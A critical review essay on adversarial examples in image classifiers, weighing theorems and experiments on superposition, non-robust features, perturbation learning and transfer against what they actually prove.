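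Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. In the ideal case, the network stores all 100 features as evenly spread directions of equal length. We can then calculate that an attack on one feature changes its reconstruction, before the final ReLU, by √(100/20) ≈ 2.24 times as much as it could without interference. Four fifths of the attack's squared length goes into the other 99 features.

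In the experiments, networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis also examined 18-layer networks trained on ImageNet, using sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned directions. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition in those networks. In the last stage of the network, a many-step attack raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351. But they couldn't change superposition directly in these networks, so they can't say how much of the vulnerability it causes.

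They explain perturbation learning only in a single table entry, where they write that it works because "adversarial attacks encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". They did not test this, and they don't explain why those circuits would be useful for recognizing the attack's target class. For example, a circuit that detects wood grain is useful for recognizing tables. If wood grain overlaps with "horse" inside the first network, an attack towards "horse" may add some wood grain to the image. The second network can then learn to associate wood grain with "horse", but this won't help it recognize clean pictures of horses.

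With random labels, the second network could still succeed by learning from the small part of the attack that changes the target feature. Deterministic labels are harder to explain, because the overlapping features would then have to predict the target class in natural images, and interference alone doesn't imply that they do. In the reconstruction task, training should even tend to separate features that often occur together, since their overlap would cause errors most often. If the overlaps differed between networks, the perturbations would be like Nakkiran's, from which a new network learns nothing.

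In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect the theory to non-robust features. He used the same small networks but multiplied 30 of the 100 input features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the weak ones non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels he tested. At the two highest levels, normally trained networks dropped none. He concludes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition.

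This outcome is unsurprising given the setup. The attack could move an input by up to 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1, while the weak features never exceed 0.2. An attacker could therefore change any weak feature by several times its largest value, and dropping these features adds little to the reconstruction error. The task also has no classes, so the weak features aren't predictive in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi acknowledges that the setting only approximates their definition. The result may explain why robust networks have less superposition, but it doesn't help explain how a second network learns the right classes.

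### How general are the features?

All the relabeling experiments described so far used supervised training, in which the network learns from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the features are also useful to networks that learn without them. They compared supervised training with three self-supervised methods:

- contrastive learning, which gives similar representations to altered copies of the same image;
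- masked image modeling, which fills in hidden parts of an image;
- diffusion, which removes added noise.

To build their non-robust training set, they paired each CIFAR-10 image with a different, randomly chosen image. They changed the second image by at most 0.5 in L2 norm so that a normally trained classifier represented it much like the first, and gave it the first image's label. This is close to random relabeling, except that the change targets a particular image's representation instead of a class score. They built a robust set in a similar way using an adversarially trained classifier, with no limit on the change.

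For each method, they trained a network on one of these sets, fitted a linear classifier to its representations using the same set's labels, and tested the classifier on clean images. They then divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for the non-robust set and 0.791 for the robust set. The supervised scores they quote from Ilyas and colleagues are much closer together, at 0.823 and 0.854.

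On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust ratio was 0.645 for supervised training and 0.141 for diffusion. (The published table gives 0.134 as the lowest ratio but also lists 0.074 for contrastive learning, so at least one of these figures is wrong.)

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, and compare them to backdoors, patterns that an attacker plants in training data to control a network's predictions. But their main comparison favors the robust set. In the non-robust set, only the faint perturbation predicts the label. A self-supervised network learns its representation without labels, so little in its training favors preserving the perturbation, and the random crops and color changes of contrastive learning may erase it. In the robust set, the visible content matches the label, so the same network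 can learn useful features from that content. The low ratios show that these methods fail to pick up the perturbations, but not that the perturbations contain nothing useful.

An experiment in the other direction avoids much of this problem. Li and colleagues computed perturbations from a contrastive network and added them to randomly chosen images. Contrastive learning on these images reached 41.80% accuracy on clean images, so self-supervised training can learn from perturbations of the right kind. Supervised training on the same images reached only 22.18%, even though it had the labels. Supervised networks trained on perturbations from the other two self-supervised methods reached only 14.11% and 12.47%.

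Transfer also depends on the training method. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same architecture. However, the separation isn't absolute. In one test, adversarial examples made with the full contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while a simpler objective, which pushed the altered image's representation away from the original's, reduced it to 33.20%.

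Feature purification offers a possible explanation. The direction Mw* builds up in the weights because it correlates with the labels, so we would not expect training without labels to favor it. The perturbations in the proofs by Kumano and colleagues also depend on the training labels, and those proofs don't imply that a network trained on another objective would learn the same pattern.

The results of Li and colleagues challenge the idea that any good learner would use the same non-robust features, but they don't contradict the definition of a useful feature, which doesn't depend on how a network learns. The features can be present in the data while which ones a network uses depends on the training objective. The comparison with backdoors goes too far, because nobody has planted patterns in the clean test images.

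Li and colleagues also retested the claim that robust training data produce robust networks. They used an L∞ budget of 4/255 and a stronger attack than Ilyas and colleagues had used. A supervised network trained on a robust set kept 12.37% accuracy under this attack. Networks trained on another robust set kept only 0.23% with contrastive learning and 2.73% with masked image modeling. Evidently, robustness also depends on how a network learns, as well as on its data.

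Usefulness is also an average over images, so a useful feature can mislead on some of them. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard and an adversarially trained 50-layer network on 50,000 clean ImageNet images. On 10.00% of the images, only the standard network was right, and on 4.28%, only the adversarially trained one was. Removing fine detail from the images in the second group corrected the standard network's prediction on 31.8% of them. Fine detail, which includes many non-robust features, can therefore push a network towards the wrong class even without an attacker.

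Some of these disagreements may not come from non-robust features, since any two separately trained networks will disagree on some images. The images were also selected because the standard network got them wrong, so almost any change to them could only help. Still, the standard network's advantage of 5.7 percentage points is what we would expect if its extra features help more often than they hurt.

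## Do the proofs show that perturbations contain non-robust features?

The proofs show this only in part. They show that perturbations carry what the first network learned and that a second network can recover it. They do not establish whether what the first network learned helps with new data or whether it is non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues combine several claims that could be true or false separately when they trace adversarial examples to features that are "highly predictive, yet brittle".

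| Claim | What the two proofs establish |
|---|---|
| Encoding: perturbations carry the training data and labels | Yes, as a weighted sum |
| Agreement: a second network recovers the first network's decisions | Yes, for inputs that meet the theorems' conditions |
| Generalization: the recovered decisions are right for new inputs | Only if the first network generalizes |
| Non-robustness: a small attack can reverse the recovered feature | No, the theorems allow either answer |
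| Reliance: networks are vulnerable because they rely on such features | No, and one appendix assumes it |
| Transfer: shared features explain why one perturbation fools many networks | Only for networks of one design trained on the same data |

### Encoding and agreement

In both papers, a perturbation is a weighted sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. If the training images are nearly orthogonal, someone who already has them can recover all their labels from a single perturbation, though the perturbation alone doesn't reveal the images. When the perturbation's target is +1, its inner product with a training image x_n has the same sign as the label y_n, because the near-orthogonality condition guarantees that the term from x_n outweighs all the others combined.

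The agreement theorems show that a second network can use this information. In the wide-network paper, Kumano and colleagues ask whether the second network can "mimic" the first, and explicitly set aside whether the first network classifies even its own training data correctly. Apart from the gaps in the proofs described earlier, the theorems answer the first question for the networks and inputs they cover.

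### Why agreement is weaker than generalization

If two networks agree on a share p of new inputs, their accuracies on those inputs can differ by at most 1 − p. High agreement therefore means the second network is about as accurate as the first, whether the first is accurate or not. For example, if the first network is right 95% of the time and the two agree on 90% of inputs, the second is right at least 85% of the time.

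The formulas also don't depend on whether the labels are correct. If we swapped the two labels throughout the first network's training set, so that every frog was labeled a horse and every horse a frog, the weighted sum would change sign and both networks would reverse their answers. The conditions for the networks to agree would stay the same, but an accuracy of 95% on the real classes would fall to 5%.

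The theorems apply even when the data has no class pattern. In the main synthetic test in the orthogonal-data paper, both the inputs and their labels were random. Kumano and colleagues correctly say this is no problem, because their theorems require only orthogonal inputs. But this also means the theorems can't imply generalization.

In a numerical example that is not from either paper, 100 training inputs come from the earlier Gaussian model, now with 10 million dimensions and class means of length 30, and the leaky ReLU has slope 0.9. These inputs are typically nearly orthogonal, so the first network behaves much like the averaging rule and classifies about 99.8% of new inputs correctly. If coin flips instead decide all the labels, including those of new inputs, the training inputs are still nearly orthogonal and the same theorem applies. The first network again fits all 100 training labels,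 but no classifier's expected accuracy on new inputs can exceed 50%.

The wide-network paper also used coin-flip labels for one of its two Gaussian data sets. Kumano and colleagues plotted the second network's accuracy on the first network's clean training data and called it the rate of "counterintuitive generalization". For the coin-flip data, this accuracy is how often the second network recovers the random labels that the first network memorized. Kumano and colleagues also measured how often the two networks agree on fresh inputs, but with random labels that doesn't show generalization either.

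This is why the proofs don't rule out Wallace's suggestion that the second network simply copies the first. The agreement theorems are close to a formal version of that suggestion, since they describe how one network's decisions pass to another whether or not those decisions reflect anything real. Memorized coin flips can shape a network's decisions without being what Crawford and colleagues call "data features", meaning features that correlate with the data distribution. The theorems don't add to the evidence that perturbations of photographs contain data features, which comes from the second network's measured accuracy on new photographs.

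A separate theorem showing that the first network generalizes could close this gap for some kinds of data. Frei and colleagues' work on benign overfitting proves that leaky ReLU networks trained on certain nearly orthogonal data generalize, even when some training labels are wrong. Combining a result like this with an agreement theorem would give a full proof of perturbation learning for such data, as long as most new inputs also met the conditions for agreement.

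### Are all the labels wrong?

Much of the surprise in perturbation learning comes from the idea that every training label is wrong. The orthogonal-data paper begins with a definition that requires the target to differ from the true label. Its formal definition drops that requirement to cover more cases, although Kumano and colleagues still say in an appendix that all the labels are wrong. With two classes, a target chosen uniformly at random matches the true label half the time, so the theorems on random labels describe data in which about half the labels are correct.

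The result is still nontrivial, because the wrongly labeled half of the data cancels most of what a network could learn from the correctly labeled half. But the theorems don't cover training on entirely wrong labels. With only two classes, labels that are always wrong are always the opposite of the truth, so the visible content predicts them perfectly. With more classes, the labels can all be wrong and still be only weakly related to the visible content.

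| Choice of target | Correct labels | What the visible class reveals about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, coin flip | About half | Nothing |
| Two classes, opposite | None | Everything |
| Ten classes, drawn from all ten | About a tenth | Nothing |
| Ten classes, drawn from the nine wrong ones | None | Only that one class is ruled out |
| Ten classes, always the next class | None | Everything |

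We can measure this for targets drawn evenly from the wrong classes. With K equally common classes, the correlation between "the image shows a cat" and "the label is cat" is

−1/(K − 1)

When every label is wrong and chosen uniformly at random, the correlation between an image's true class and its assigned label is −1 for two classes, about −0.11 for ten and about −0.001 for a thousand. A two-class theorem therefore can't match the conditions of the ten-class experiment by Kumano and colleagues, in which all the labels were wrong but the visible content barely predicted them. The theorem has to use either labels that are half correct or labels that the visible content predicts perfectly.

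The theorems are also weakest for opposite labels, so the evidence that a classifier can learn the right classes from small perturbations when every label is wrong comes from experiments.

### Robust or non-robust?

In the orthogonal-data paper, Kumano and colleagues write, "We do not consider whether adversarial perturbations are robust or non-robust." Their theorems are compatible with either possibility.

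In the Gaussian example, an attacker with a budget of 5 can move each input by 5. When the class means have length 30, new inputs lie on average 2.8 from the first network's boundary, on the correct side. The attack moves them to an average of 2.2 on the wrong side, so the feature is useful and non-robust. When the class means have length 60, the average distance is 11.2 and the attack reduces it to 6.2, so the feature is robust. In both cases the inputs are typically nearly orthogonal before and after the attack, so the formula for the second network's decision holds. The perturbations therefore push the second network towards the first network's feature whether or not that feature is robust.

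The answer can also depend on which inputs we average over. The training inputs in this example are at a distance of about 320 from the boundary, because the network has fitted their noise as well as their class, so the feature is robust on the training set for either length of the class means. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) makes this dependence explicit by evaluating usefulness and robustness on different distributions.

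That paper also defines a feature more narrowly, as the output of a single neuron in the layer before the final classifier. By this definition, the network in the orthogonal-data proof ends up with only two distinct features, because its hidden units converge to two sets of weights. In the wide-network proof, the hidden units stay close to their random initial weights, so each one correlates with the class mostly by chance. The network's accuracy comes from small adjustments across millions of units, and no single unit needs to be a useful feature.

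As Nakkiran objected, the formal definition of a non-robust feature is so easy to satisfy that even a network's own prediction can meet it. If two classes are equally common and a network is right on 95% of clean inputs and 5% of attacked ones, its prediction, written as +1 or −1, has a correlation with the label of 0.9 on clean inputs and −0.9 under attack. The prediction is therefore a useful, non-robust feature, and the same holds for any accurate classifier that an attack usually fools. A theorem about agreement between whole networks therefore can't show that the part of the input the attack changes is predictive on its own.

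### Do networks rely on these features?

A proof that reliance on non-robust features causes vulnerability would have to show why training favors them when robust features are also available. The two papers instead start from whatever the first network has learned, except in the appendix on opposite labels. There, Kumano and colleagues assume reliance on non-robust features, so their conclusion can't be evidence for it.

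*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) comes closer to proving that networks rely on non-robust features. It assumes that robust features are sparse and non-robust features are dense. For a two-layer convolutional network, it proves that ordinary gradient descent learns mainly the non-robust features, which makes the network vulnerable to adversarial examples. Adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones. Experiments on the image data sets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN support these results.

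This proves that the model relies on non-robust features, but the proof assumes data constructed to contain them. Under Allen-Zhu and Li's different assumptions, the vulnerability comes from a mixture that adds little to accuracy. Experiments are needed to determine which account fits photographs.

The 2024 result also doesn't directly explain perturbation learning, because its perturbations point along the negative of a non-robust feature. With two classes, removing evidence for one can amount to adding evidence for the other. But with ten classes, a perturbation that only makes a frog image less frog-like doesn't contain horse features for a second network to learn.

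Engstrom and colleagues themselves say that a data set can contain useful, non-robust features that not every model learns, and that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the ones that cause adversarial examples. So even a proof that photographs contain non-robust features would not show that they make a given network vulnerable.

### Does this explain transfer?

Kumano and colleagues list transfer among the phenomena the feature hypothesis explains, since different networks may respond to the same features in a perturbation. But their theorems are about a second network trained on the perturbations. In transfer, the second network is usually trained on clean data and then fooled by adversarial examples made for the first.

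The theorem by Frei and colleagues implies that two networks of the design in the orthogonal-data proof end up with the same decision boundary if they train on the same nearly orthogonal data with the same activation slope, whatever their widths and starting weights. Every adversarial example therefore transfers between them. The wide-network theorems also hold for two networks with independent starting weights, but only if both have the same one-hidden-layer form. Neither proof covers transfer between, say, a convolutional network and a network of a quite different design, which the experiments with several architectures tested.

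Transfer between networks trained on different data is harder to explain. In the Gaussian example with class means of length 30, two networks trained on separate sets of 100 inputs each classify about 99.8% of new inputs correctly. But each has mostly learned the noise in its own training set, and the cosine of the angle between their weight directions is only about 0.009. An attack of length 5 on the first network moves a typical new input across that network's boundary, but only about 0.045 toward the second network's boundary, which is 2.8 away. So the adversarial examples almost never transfer, even though the attacked feature is useful and non-robust.

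Larger class means would increase the overlap, but near-orthogonality keeps the cosine below one quarter in this model. Adversarial examples transfer much more readily between real networks trained on separate sets of images. Networks trained on photographs must therefore have more in common than the orthogonal-data proof allows, and that proof can't explain why.

### What the authors can fairly claim

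The wide-network paper says the earlier one showed that perturbations contain class features and that "classifiers can generalize from them". It also calls the two papers' conclusions equivalent. If "generalize" means classifying new data correctly, these summaries are stronger than what the theorems prove.

But there is a good case that the papers justify the weaker form of the feature hypothesis. The proofs give a mechanism for both puzzling parts of the 2019 experiment, which were how a pattern that looks like noise could carry class information and how a network could learn it from apparently wrong labels. On this view, the theorems link the two networks, and ordinary test results already show that the first can classify new photographs. Proving generalization on photographs as well would require explaining why ordinary training works, which is a much larger problem.

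The coin-flip experiments also support this defense. When the labels have no pattern and the second network sees only perturbed noise, it can reliably recover the labels only from the perturbations. The lack of a pattern makes the experiments useless as evidence of generalization but good evidence of encoding and agreement.

However, the weaker hypothesis can't support all the claims the papers base on it. Kumano and colleagues also use it to explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate. They argue that these networks discard "brittle yet predictive features", but this explanation requires the features to be brittle and ordinary networks to rely on them. The orthogonal-data paper likewise says its results support a series of earlier studies, several of which try to separate robust from non-robust features, but it sets that distinction aside in the next sentence.
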